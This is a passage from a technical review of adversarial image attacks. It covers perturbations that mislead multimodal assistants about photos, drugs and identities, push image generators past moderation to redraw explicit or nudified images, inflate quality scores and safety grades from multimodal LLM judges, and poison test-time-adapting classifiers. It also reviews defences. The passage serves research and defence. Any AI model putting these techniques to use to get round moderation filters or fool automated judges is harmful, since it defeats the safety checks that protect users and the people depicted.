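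The experiments used a basic method that other researchers proposed in 2016, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They covered six assistants (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2) and several image generators. The table gives the results for the four harms.

| Harm | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Calling photographs of eight historical events fake, five tries each | Claude 37.5%, Qwen 47.5%, GPT and Llama 67.5%, Grok 97.5%, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 100% |
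| Damage to individuals | Naming a chosen public figure instead of the one shown, 90 pictures | Gemini 22.2%, Llama 35.6%, Qwen 48.9%, Grok 54.4% |
| Evading moderation | Redrawing explicit pictures, 100 altered versions | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 82%, Grok's generator 92%, GPT 5.4 Image 2 94% |
| Evading moderation | Removing clothing from pictures of women, 100 altered versions | Grok's generator 81% |
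| Evading moderation | Making new pictures of public figures, 100 altered versions | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 86% |
| Skewed product advice | Single examples | No rates |

In the misinformation test, all six models called seven of the eight photographs fake at least once in five tries. To test for dangerous advice, which falls under the same harm, the researchers used a budget of 32 to alter a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, so that it resembled a prenatal supplement. Five models said in all five tries that the pictured drug was safe during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

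Attacks made the four models in the identity test fail to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but made them name the attacker's chosen person far less often. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 weren't in that test because they refuse to identify people, but they didn't refuse consistently. Both declined to say who appeared in an altered news report of a drug arrest, but when shown an altered report of an actor's death, they named Elon Musk every time, even though the headline gave the actor's name.

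Web searches don't reliably correct such mistakes. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

The generators refused every unaltered request in the moderation tests, so all the acceptances in the table are due to the attack. Two commercial detectors of explicit pictures also rated the altered versions as neutral. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that the redrawn pictures kept the explicit content. In a sample of the public-figure pictures, most showed the intended person exactly and some showed only a resemblance.

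To test product advice, the researchers paired a $50 watch with a $440 one. All the models preferred the expensive watch at first, but switched to the cheap one when the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that acts for its user, recommended a candy toy watch from a page of search results because the researchers had altered the toy's picture to resemble an Apple Watch. These examples show that the attack can work, but not how often a dishonest seller would succeed.

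Text in the picture was the main obstacle to these attacks. Assistants read printed words well, so an attack on a news report failed if it altered only the photograph. Even when the attack altered the whole page, the model read the real headline when asked what the article said. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed four times the usual budget for the same reason.

Long answers could also reveal the attack. When asked an open question about an altered box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, Grok warned against taking it during pregnancy but then named Roaccutane. An attacker who also writes the question can ask for a one-sentence answer, which isn't possible when the attack relies on strangers to ask.

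Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but they received no reply.

### How far the figures carry

The tests of M-Attack-V2 used 100 random pairs of source and target images, so the two images were often very different, such as a landscape and a kitchen. An attacker can choose a well-matched pair instead. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping one person's identity for another's worked better between people of the same gender, though this is tentative because the test included only ten people.

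An attacker can also test several versions of a picture from a private account and publish one that works. If each version has a 22% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five will work. The tests leave a short record, which need not contain near-identical pictures if each attempt starts from a different photograph.

The published rates are less stable than they look. With 100 pairs and a true rate of 60%, chance alone typically shifts the result by about five points. Zhao and colleagues measured M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna several times at a budget of 16 and got 76% in the main comparison, 58% in the run that varied the budget and 61% with 1,000 pairs. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models under attack, judged the answers. It read only their text, so the altered pictures couldn't mislead it directly, but automated judges still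 make mistakes.

Results from other groups differ more. The original M-Attack paper reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 86% for the same attack on GPT-4o, 69% on Gemini 3 Flash and 63% on GPT-5-mini. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compared its new method with M-Attack-V2 on five models, using 1,000 pairs for each. M-Attack-V2 reached at most 25% on GPT-5.6 Luna, far below its results on the newer GPT-6 Luna. The new method reached 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna and averaged 66.7% over the five models.

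Providers change their models without notice, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) warns that repeating a test with the same model name and question may not give the same answers. Low attack success rates are not permanent either, since each new attack in this series has done better than the previous one on the models that resisted it.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, sorts defences into those that retrain the model, those that update it while it answers, and those that leave it unchanged and modify the input or its embedding. Retraining on adversarially altered images helps, but it takes a lot of computing and may not protect against new kinds of attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested assistants with encoders retrained in this way against transfer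 attacks built on several surrogate models. These assistants correctly named the main object in an image 10% to 12% more often than the closest alternatives.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, defends an assistant by changing the question instead of the picture. A language model rewords the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions about visible facts. The assistant answers all fifteen, the language model combines each set of three answers into one, and a vote among the five results decides the final answer. An attacked model asked whether a picture mainly shows jeans or a T-shirt might say jeans, but its answers about which part of the body the garment covers and how prominent it is may point to the T-shirt.

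PDA was tested mainly on LLaVA, using an attack with full access to the weights and a budget of 2/255. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smaller version of LLaVA, alongside results for two encoders retrained on altered images.

| Defence | Questions about photographs, no attack | Same, under attack | Object recognition, no attack | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
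| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| Retrained encoder, TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Retrained encoder, FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

PDA protects about as well as retraining, or better, and doesn't make ordinary answers worse, but it makes them slower. On the larger LLaVA, the full version took 15.5 seconds per image, up from 4.5 without PDA, and the lightest version took 5.5.

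Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. These attackers computed a perturbation that works on average over many rewordings of the question, many ways of splitting it, or both. PDA's accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 75% to 72% when the attack allowed for rewordings, 70% when it allowed for splits, and 74% when it allowed for both. The attack that allowed for both should have done at least as well as the other two, so these attacks were probably not as strong as they could have been.

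The tests of PDA on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini used only perturbations computed on LLaVA without regard to the defense, so they don't cover an attacker who knows about it. PDA raised accuracy on the attacked pictures by 5 to 10 points, for example from 81% to 90% for GPT-5 on questions about photographs. The paper doesn't report these models' accuracy on unaltered pictures. PDA improved LLaVA's object recognition by 13 points even without an attack, so part of the gain on the commercial models may have nothing to do with robustness.

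PDA works best when an attack changes some answers but not others, because a vote can then correct the errors. An attack like M-Attack-V2 replaces the content of the whole picture, so fifteen questions may get consistent answers about the wrong picture. The five models that called Roaccutane safe each did so in all five tries. Xu and colleagues tested PDA against three attacks that don't use the victim's weights, including AnyAttack, and it raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. They didn't test M-Attack or M-Attack-V2.

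Zhang and colleagues expect little from defending the model itself. They cite three reviews in which attackers who knew about a defence defeated all ten detection methods tested, seven of nine published defences, and all thirteen defences in a later set. They have more hope for the systems around the model. Assistants could explain what they see, because a user may notice the mistake in a long answer about the wrong drug. Platforms could limit how widely an assistant's verdicts spread or help to circulate corrections. Cameras could also sign their photographs cryptographically, so that software could detect later changes. That would help with news pictures, but a seller could alter a photograph of a watch and upload it unsigned unless the shop required signatures.

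## Models that grade images

Some deployed models give an image a numerical grade instead of a label or a sentence. The grade may measure how sharp and clean a photograph looks, how attractive it is, or how well a generated picture matches its prompt. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) point out in *BiRQA* that search engines such as Bing use quality grades to rank images, and that public benchmarks use them to compare image-processing software. A seller or benchmark entrant therefore has a reason to raise a grade without improving the picture.

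For most of these models, researchers ask many people to rate each picture and train the model to predict the average rating. A full-reference model compares a picture with a clean original, for example to measure compression damage. A no-reference model grades the picture alone, which is necessary when no original is available, as with an uploaded photograph.

### Small gains and reversed rankings

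An attack on a model that grades images can raise the grade even if it only partly works, whereas an attack on a classifier fails unless the image crosses the decision boundary. An attacker with query access also sees the grade itself and can estimate its gradient with paired queries, as Ilyas and colleagues did on Google's service.

Suppose a photo site ranks five pictures by grades out of 100, and the owner of picture D alters it to gain five points.

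| Picture | Grade before | Place before | Grade after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 1 | 78 | 2 |
| B | 77 | 2 | 77 | 3 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 75 | 4 |
| D | 74 | 4 | 79 | 1 |
| E | 61 | 5 | 61 | 5 |

D goes from fourth to first. The same five points would have left E in last place.

The mean change in grade across the five pictures is only one point, which makes the attack look harmless. Spearman's rank correlation compares the places instead. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely, and for n pictures it is

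rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in place) / (n × (n² − 1))

A, B and C each drop one place and D climbs three, so the squared rank changes sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 and the rank correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. If an attacker instead raised all five pictures' scores by 20 points, the mean change would be 20 and the rank correlation would be 1.

An attack can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Beyond Score Changes* (2024) targets both measures in a single attack. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) splits a collection into better and worse pictures, then lowers the grades of the better ones and raises those of the worse ones. It also gives the attack a boundary again by having the attacker set a target grade, look for a small change that reaches it, and then set a more distant target.

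These attacks alter a whole collection, while a contestant usually controls only their own entry. A low rank correlation shows that a model's ordering is easy to disrupt, but how many places one contestant can gain depends on the gaps between neighbouring scores.

### SEGA, a transfer attack on grades

In 2022 Shumitskaya and co-workers computed a single noise pattern that, when added to almost any picture, raised the grade a quality model gave it. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) counts this universal perturbation among the first attacks on quality models. In 2023 Shumitskaya's group trained a network to produce a separate pattern for each picture. Both methods used a model's weights, and patterns computed on one quality model often had little effect on another.

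In *SEGA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed poor transfer between models to noise in the surrogate's gradient. A network's slope at a single picture reflects many small local bumps that other networks don't share, so the team averaged the slopes at several copies of the picture, each with random noise added. For example, suppose that raising a certain pixel value raises the target's grade, but the surrogate's slope for that value is −1 at the original picture. If the slopes at four noisy copies are +2, +1, +3 and −1, their average is +1.25, which has the correct sign.

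SEGA averages again over several surrogates and then takes one step, moving pixel values by about 8 out of 255 in the direction of the slope's sign. It lowers grades above 50 and raises the rest. Because the sign step would move a value with a slope of 0.0001 as far as one with a slope of 10, SEGA skips values whose slopes are tiny. It also skips areas where people would notice a change of that size, such as smooth sky.

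A theorem limits the gap between the estimated slope and the target's true one:

error ≤ (Lσ + C/σ) × (the average length of the random noise)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, L measures how quickly the target's slope changes from place to place, and C is the largest disagreement between a surrogate's grades and the target's. Too little noise makes C/σ large, and too much makes Lσ large. The noise length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so for a photograph the limit is far too loose to predict anything. Experiments showed the same trade-off, though, with the attack doing best at noise of about 10 out of 255 and worse at 5 or 25. On one target, smoothing alone cut the rank correlation between grades before and after the attack from 0.84 to 0.67, using several surrogates alone cut it to 0.79, and combining the two cut it to 0.57.

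Each of four no-reference models was the target in turn, with the other three as surrogates. The table compares SEGA with a later version of the universal perturbation, computed on whichever surrogate worked best for it. The images come from CLIVE, a set of photographs rated by people.

| Target | Universal: mean change | Universal: rank correlation | SEGA: mean change | SEGA: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
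| HyperIQA | 16.8 | 0.73 | 12.2 | 0.68 |
| DBCNN | 13.3 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 0.56 |
| LinearityIQA | 15.8 | 0.66 | 17.9 | 0.50 |
| LIQE | 6.4 | 0.94 | 15.1 | 0.83 |

On the first two targets, the universal pattern moved the grades further than SEGA did but disturbed their order less, probably because it tends to push all the grades in the same direction. On KonIQ-10k, a larger collection, it disturbed the order more than SEGA did on two of the four targets.

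Liu and colleagues also tried two query attacks on DBCNN, each needing up to about 10,000 queries per picture. One changed grades by 41 points on average, four times as much as SEGA, but still left a rank correlation of 0.68. SEGA took 1.3 seconds per picture, and the query attacks took about 29.

Some of each drop in score may reflect a real loss of quality. SEGA's altered pictures scored about 0.86 to 0.88 on a standard index of similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, so the noise can be visible. A good photograph with visible noise should get a lower grade. Nobody asked people to grade the altered pictures again, so it is unknown how much of each drop is justified.

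### Language models as judges

Developers of image generators now often use a multimodal language model to grade the images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, June 2026) tests two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with eleven published methods for turning their answers into a grade out of 100. Some methods ask one question, such as whether the image shows what the request described, and use the probability of "Yes" as the grade. Others split the request into many small questions and combine the answers, and the rest ask the model for a grade directly.

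The attacker could change only the picture, and could shift each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker knew the request, the safety policy and the grading method, since benchmarks usually publish them. In the main tests, the attacker also had the judge's weights.

Attacks designed for other tasks raised grades only slightly. Writing the request across the picture in translucent letters added 7.9 points to LLaVA's yes-probability grade and 0.6 to Qwen's. The researchers' own attack splits the request into yes-or-no questions and alters the picture until the model tends to answer "Yes" to all of them. It also moves the model's internal state towards its average state for unaltered pictures that received high grades. Altering the picture to produce the answer "100" directly worked much less well, because it ties the change to one style of grading.

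The table gives average grades for 750 generated pictures before and after the attack. The last two columns use perturbations computed on the small Qwen model.

| How the judge grades | LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 32 billion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 | 79.2 → 90.6 | not tested |
| Many small questions (DSG) | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 | 87.7 → 93.2 | not tested |
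| Asks for a mark (T2I-CompBench++) | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 | 84.8 → 90.8 | 83.9 → 84.6 |
| Asks for a mark (VIEScore) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 | 87.8 → 92.4 | 78.5 → 78.8 |

The four methods in the table raised the larger Qwen model's grades by 4.6 to 11.4 points without needing its weights. Any of these gains would move D to first place in the invented ranking. Wang and colleagues also describe the attack as successful against GPT-5, but the three gains were 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points. Random noise shifted the small Qwen model's grades by up to 0.8 points, so the GPT-5 gains are too small to tell from chance. If repeated runs confirmed it, a steady gain of 0.7 points could still matter on a leaderboard where the leading systems are tenths of a point apart.

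Safety grades rose further. The attack on 750 unsafe pictures was meant to make the judge see a harmless scene. With a short prompt asking for a safety grade, the average grade from Qwen rose from 27.9 to 83.3. Grades from two models trained specifically to grade safety also rose, by 34 and 27 points.

Increasing the perturbation budget stopped helping at about 12 out of 255, and simpler attacks did worse beyond that point. The researchers warn that larger changes can become visible, and a judge, unlike a classifier, may give the image a lower score because of them.

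The researchers tested four ways of cleaning the image before grading, all on the small Qwen model, with the probability of a "yes" answer as the grade. Images that had not been attacked averaged 75.4. The researchers then adapted the attack by simulating the cleaning while computing the perturbation.

| Cleaning | Grade after the original attack | Grade after the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 88.9 |
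| JPEG compression | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Blurring | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random cropping | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Purification with an image generator | 79.3 | not tested |

Cropping and purification removed most of the gain from an attacker who didn't expect them. JPEG compression and blurring increased the gain when the attacker expected them. The remaining gain under blurring may be larger than it looks, because in another test blurring lowered this judge's grade for unaltered pictures by 8 points.

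### Limits on how far a grade can move

Meleshin and colleagues consider quality models harder to defend than classifiers because a quality model has to grade small changes, such as faint compression marks, that a classifier can learn to ignore.

Some defences guarantee a limit on how far an attack can move each picture's grade. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to 2,000 copies of the picture, grades each copy, and reports the median. Altering the picture slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but it still overlaps heavily with the original distribution, so the median can't move far. If the perturbation's total length is half the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original copies' grades. At twice the standard deviation, the limits widen to the 2.3 and 97.7 percentiles.

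The noise hides the flaws that the model is supposed to grade. With the stronger of two settings, plain median smoothing lowered the rank correlation with people's ratings on KonIQ-10k by 0.38. Removing the noise with a small network before grading reduced that drop to 0.085, and the guaranteed range was 4.3% of the scale on average. With that range, D in the invented ranking could rise about two points, enough to pass C but not A or B. Grading a picture took about 300 times as long.

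The guarantee covers only tiny changes. The stronger setting allows a change with a total length (ℓ2 norm) of up to 0.36, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 512 by 384 pixel image, that is about 0.12 out of 255 per value. The attack on the judges is allowed to change every value by 8, which gives a length of about 24, or about 67 times the limit.

*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds noise to 512 numbers that the network extracts from the picture, rather than to the pixels. The large part of the network therefore runs once, and only a small final part runs 2,000 times. At the highest noise level, the grades had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, against 0.70 for the earlier defence, but the same amount of noise doesn't give the same protection in both methods. Grading took 33 milliseconds, or 6.9 seconds when the limits were also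 calculated.

To convert the noise into an allowed change to the picture, the method divides it by the greatest factor by which the network magnifies a small change:

allowed change = noise level / greatest magnification

The method measures the magnification at the picture itself and assumes that the network is linear nearby. Real networks are not, so the result is an estimate rather than a proof, even though it is called "certified". The method also gave no limits for 1.5% of pictures.

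Meleshin and colleagues instead insert, near the end of the network, a layer that can't magnify changes in its input. They then prune the network and retrain it briefly. The table compares this with two ways of retraining an image-quality model called KonCept. Correlation is between the model's grades and people's ratings, and a rise of 1 in the grade equals the model's full range of grades in training.

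| Defence | Rank correlation, no attack | Average rise from a universal perturbation | Rise under an eight-step attack, combined over several budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 1.276 | 1.190 |
| Layer that doesn't magnify changes | 0.884 | 0.396 | 0.534 |
| Training that penalises steep slopes | 0.794 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| Training on altered pictures | 0.815 | 0.633 | 0.078 |

The layer reduced accuracy the least, but retraining protected much better against the stronger attack. The other layers can still magnify changes, so the design doesn't limit how much the whole network magnifies them. The layer also didn't help every model. On TReS, the rise from the universal perturbation grew from 0.472 to 0.503.

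Nobody has rated the altered pictures used in training, and the original ratings may no longer be right for them. Gushchin and colleagues therefore leave half of each training batch unaltered, as anchors. If an altered picture's original rating lies between the ratings of two anchors, its grade must lie between their grades, and training penalizes the model when it doesn't. Suppose the anchors' grades are within 0.1 points of people's ratings on a ten-point scale, every altered picture's original rating has an anchor's rating within 0.25 points on each side, and no grade violates the order by more than 0.1 points. The largest error in the batch is then at most 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45 points. This bound is proven only for batches that meet these conditions, which an operator can check in training but not for a stranger's upload.

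The defence lowered the full-reference model's rank correlation with people's ratings only from 0.954 to 0.941 on unaltered pictures. The model was then tested against four attack methods that weren't used in its training, with full access to its weights and a budget of 8 out of 255. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.83 with the defence and 0.30 to 0.57 without it, so even the defended model would put many altered pictures in the wrong order.

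## Shared classifiers that adapt to each batch of inputs

The classifiers, assistants and grading models in the attacks above were frozen. Developers use test-time adaptation because a classifier trained on clear photographs often fails on foggy or noisy ones, and nobody can supply correct labels while the service is running.

Adapting can greatly reduce errors. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* with CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures damaged by noise, blur, bad weather and similar effects. On the most heavily damaged pictures, a frozen classifier got 43.8% wrong, while seven adapting versions got 16% to 21% wrong. But a shared model that adapts to all its inputs also learns from any pictures an attacker submits.

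### Adjusting averages and adjusting parameters

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them so that the typical value is 0 and the typical spread is 1:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A frozen classifier normalizes its internal values with a mean and standard deviation recorded during training. An adapting classifier recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the batch it is processing, perhaps 200 pictures. If fog raises an internal value by 3 in every picture, the batch mean also rises by 3, so subtracting the mean removes the increase.

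Many methods also change some of the model's parameters, often just the few numbers with which each normalisation layer scales and shifts its output. Without labels, the model can't measure its errors, so it reduces the uncertainty of its own predictions instead. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here each p is the model's confidence in one class. Confidences of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. After each batch, the method changes the parameters slightly to lower the entropy. This raises the model's confidence in the labels it already gives, which helps if most of them are right.

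Adaptation can go wrong without an attacker. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for models that keep adapting without ever being reset. Training on wrong labels makes such a model repeat its mistakes, and over a long run it can lose abilities it had before deployment. Averages are unreliable when batches are small or contain similar pictures, such as consecutive frames from a car's camera, which mostly show the same kinds of object.

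### How one user's picture changes another's label

Suppose twenty customers each send one picture, and consider a single internal value for each. The nineteen honest values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's value is 20. The batch mean is then 20/20 = 1. The average of the squares is (19 × 1 + 400)/20 = 20.95, so the variance is 19.95 and the standard deviation about 4.47. An honest value of 0.5 becomes

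(0.5 − 1) / 4.47 = −0.11

Without the attacker, the value would have stayed at 0.5. In many networks the next step replaces negative values with zero, so the change of sign deletes this information about an honest customer's picture.

The attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the batch. One value of 20 in a batch of 200 would move the mean by only 0.1, and the honest value would stay positive at 0.23. Ten such values in a batch of 200 would have the same effect as one in a batch of 20.

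The batch averages disappear with the batch, but changes to the parameters remain. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score s, labels it "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and has a confidence in "cat" of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Adaptation changes only a constant added to every score. To lower the entropy, each update adds the batch average of s × p × (1 − p), multiplied by the learning rate, to this constant. Four cats scoring 1.5 and four dogs scoring −1.5 cancel out. An attacker adds two more photographs of dogs, also scoring −1.5, making a batch of ten. Each contributes −0.224 before averaging, so with a learning rate of 1 the constant falls by about 0.045 per batch. After five such batches it has fallen by about 0.23. Another user's cat picture that would have scored 0.2 now scores −0.03, so the model labels it "dog". The attacker caused this lasting shift using only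 ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

### Ten pictures in a batch of two hundred

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to attack this dependence between pictures. In each trial, they randomly picked a target picture from a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it. They left the target unchanged and altered a few other pictures in the batch. At each step, they calculated how the altered pictures shifted the shared averages and so the target's score, then adjusted their pixels to push the score towards the wrong label. They mostly ignored the parameter updates, so they didn't need to know which adaptation method the service used.

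The table gives the percentage of trials in which the victim's picture received the chosen label, with ranges covering six adaptation methods. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted versions of image datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Malicious pictures out of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | not reported | not reported | 58–81 |
| 10 (5%) | 23–26 | 26–47 | 93–99 |
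| 20 (10%) | 46–55 | 72–94 | 100 |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93 | 99.9–100 | not reported |

When 5% of the batch was malicious, the attack succeeded in over 92% of trials on ImageNet-C for every method, but in only about a quarter of trials on CIFAR-10-C. Success rose with the number of classes, but the ImageNet images were also larger and the network was different. The number of normalisation layers may also matter. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C and a method that only recalculated averages, the attack succeeded in 93% of trials on a network with 28 such layers and 79% on one with 16.

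In these tests, the attacker could alter the malicious pictures without limit. When Wu and colleagues limited the change to 8 out of 255 per pixel value, the attack needed 32 malicious pictures to succeed nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C. The attack could also target all the honest pictures in a batch. Twenty malicious pictures raised the error rate on honest ImageNet-C pictures from 48% to 79% when the classifier adapted only by recalculating its averages.

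The attacker in this study knows the model's parameters just before each batch and can see the other customers' pictures, including the victim's. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example. An ordinary customer has neither kind of access, and the study doesn't measure how well the attack would work without it.

### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Su and colleagues argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger, and they set four conditions for a realistic test:

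- The attacker may know the published weights from which the model started, but not its current weights, because the updates happen on the provider's machines.
- The attacker can't see other customers' pictures.
- Every picture the attacker sends counts towards the attack's budget, including harmless ones sent to test the model, since a long run of queries from one user could raise an alarm.
- The attack happens while the service is adapting, among other people's queries. The attacker can't poison the model beforehand or take over the whole stream.

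The attack by Wu and colleagues violates the first two conditions. TePA, another 2023 attack, violates the last because it feeds the model all its poisoned images before normal use begins.

Su and colleagues changed both attacks to fit the conditions and designed two of their own. Their attacker starts with a surrogate that has the published weights and, after each query, trains it to match the service's confidences, so that it roughly follows the service as it changes. The attacker computes perturbations on this surrogate. One kind of poisoned picture makes the model spread its confidence evenly over all the wrong classes, which produces large parameter updates. The other makes the model confident in a single wrong class, with the wrong classes balanced so that no one label dominates.

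Both kinds also keep the picture's internal statistics close to those of an ordinary picture. Otherwise the model may treat the poisoned pictures as a separate group, and what it learns from them doesn't carry over to unpoisoned ones. On the simplest adaptation method, this constraint raised the error rate from 20% to 54% when the attack used confident wrong labels.

The table gives the percentage of honest customers' CIFAR-10-C pictures that the model misclassified. Su and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it includes errors the model makes without an attack. TENT reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, and EATA does so only on pictures the model is already fairly sure about. CoTTA averages the model's parameters with their earlier values, and ROID averages them with the original model's.

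| Attack | TENT | EATA | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, changed to fit the conditions | 26.0 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| TePA, changed to fit the conditions | 33.8 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| Confident wrong labels | 54.1 | 45.2 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
| Evenly spread wrong labels | 73.9 | 29.7 | 17.5 | 17.0 |

Under these conditions the older attacks do little harm to CoTTA or ROID, which supports the conclusion that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier studies suggested. But this doesn't hold for every method. The new attacks leave TENT with a 73.9% error rate, compared with 43.8% for a classifier that never adapts, so a service that chose TENT to cope with noisy pictures would do better to switch adaptation off.

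On ImageNet-C, the evenly spread labels raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0% but CoTTA's only from 63.0% to 63.8%. TENT was already unstable on CIFAR-100-C, where its error rate without an attack was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the frozen classifier. One older poisoning method reduced TENT's error there to 33.9%, so an attacker who can't see the results on other people's pictures may end up improving those results.

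### Measuring a model that keeps changing

The surrogate solves another problem for the attacker. Query attacks on frozen models, such as the paired queries against Google's service, compare two scores from the same function. Su and colleagues point out that an adapting model changes with each query, so the second score comes from a different function.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the hidden score was 3a − b, and four queries returned 202, 198, 204 and 196. Suppose the model adapts after every query, and each near-identical picture increases its confidence in the label, adding 8 to all later scores. The attacker now receives 202, 206, 220 and 220. The slopes along the two patterns are −2 and 0 instead of 2 and 4, so the estimated gradient is (−1, −1) instead of (3, −1). The attacker lowers both pixel values, although raising the first would increase the score.

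Repeating a query and averaging the answers works against random purifiers but doesn't help here, because each repeat changes the model further. The score also depends on which other users' images are in the same batch.

How much protection this gives depends on how fast the model learns. The drift of 8 in the example is large, and a model that updates in tiny steps would hardly move during a few hundred queries. Su and colleagues treat repeated querying as ruled out and don't measure how much the drift hinders it.

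The changes can also help an attacker who wants to damage the model. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) presents an attack that needs neither the model's weights nor altered pictures. The attacker submits labelled photographs of one class, keeps those the model gets wrong, and resubmits them repeatedly. Many adaptation methods train on randomly flipped, shifted or recoloured copies of each picture, so the model learns the mistake for similar pictures too. The decision boundary moves into the attacked class, so the model misclassifies more of its pictures and the attacker has more to resubmit. In a simulation with a very simple classifier, the model collapsed only when the attacker resubmitted misclassified pictures and the method trained on randomly changed copies, both together.

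Hoang and colleagues ran the attack on seven adaptation methods, using 500 batches of 64 pictures (32,000 in total). The table gives the average error rate, in per cent, for the frozen classifier and four of the seven methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, before → under attack | CIFAR-100-C, before → under attack | ImageNet-C, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 72.9 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 75.2 → 75.9 |
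| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 42.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2 | 28.9 → 47.3 | 70.6 → 75.4 |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0 | 36.1 → 56.9 | 77.4 → 79.8 |

On CIFAR-100-C, all seven methods did worse under attack than the frozen classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, they all did much better than the frozen classifier even under attack, because it performed very poorly on those noisy images.

The attack works without inside knowledge, but it doesn't meet all the conditions set by Su and colleagues. It occupies the service's stream for a long time, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. It also sends exact copies, which are easy to match against a record of fingerprints such as Blacklight's. A service without such a record might fail to detect the attack, since each picture is an ordinary photograph.

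### Slowing the damage down

The methods that withstood these attacks have features that other services can copy. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy reduction on CIFAR-10-C and added defences one at a time. The table gives the error rate on benign pictures under their two attacks.

| Method | Confident wrong labels | Evenly spread wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 |
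| Entropy reduction | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| … learning only from confident predictions | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| … and requiring the same answer for altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| … and averaging the parameters over time | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| … and restoring some original parameters | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Restoring some original parameters, without the other defences | 29.7 | 50.7 |

The confidence threshold skips any picture whose prediction entropy is above 5% of the maximum. With ten classes, the model must give one label a probability of at least about 97.5% before it learns from the picture. This halves the damage from evenly spread labels but helps much less against confident wrong labels.

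To average over time, the service keeps a second set of parameters. After each batch, it sets them to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the newly updated ones. A single bad batch therefore barely changes the average, but a persistent attacker can still move it. If the updated parameters stay at a poisoned value, the average gets halfway there after about 700 batches. Hoang and colleagues likewise found that slower averaging reduced the harm from resubmitted mistakes but did not remove it.

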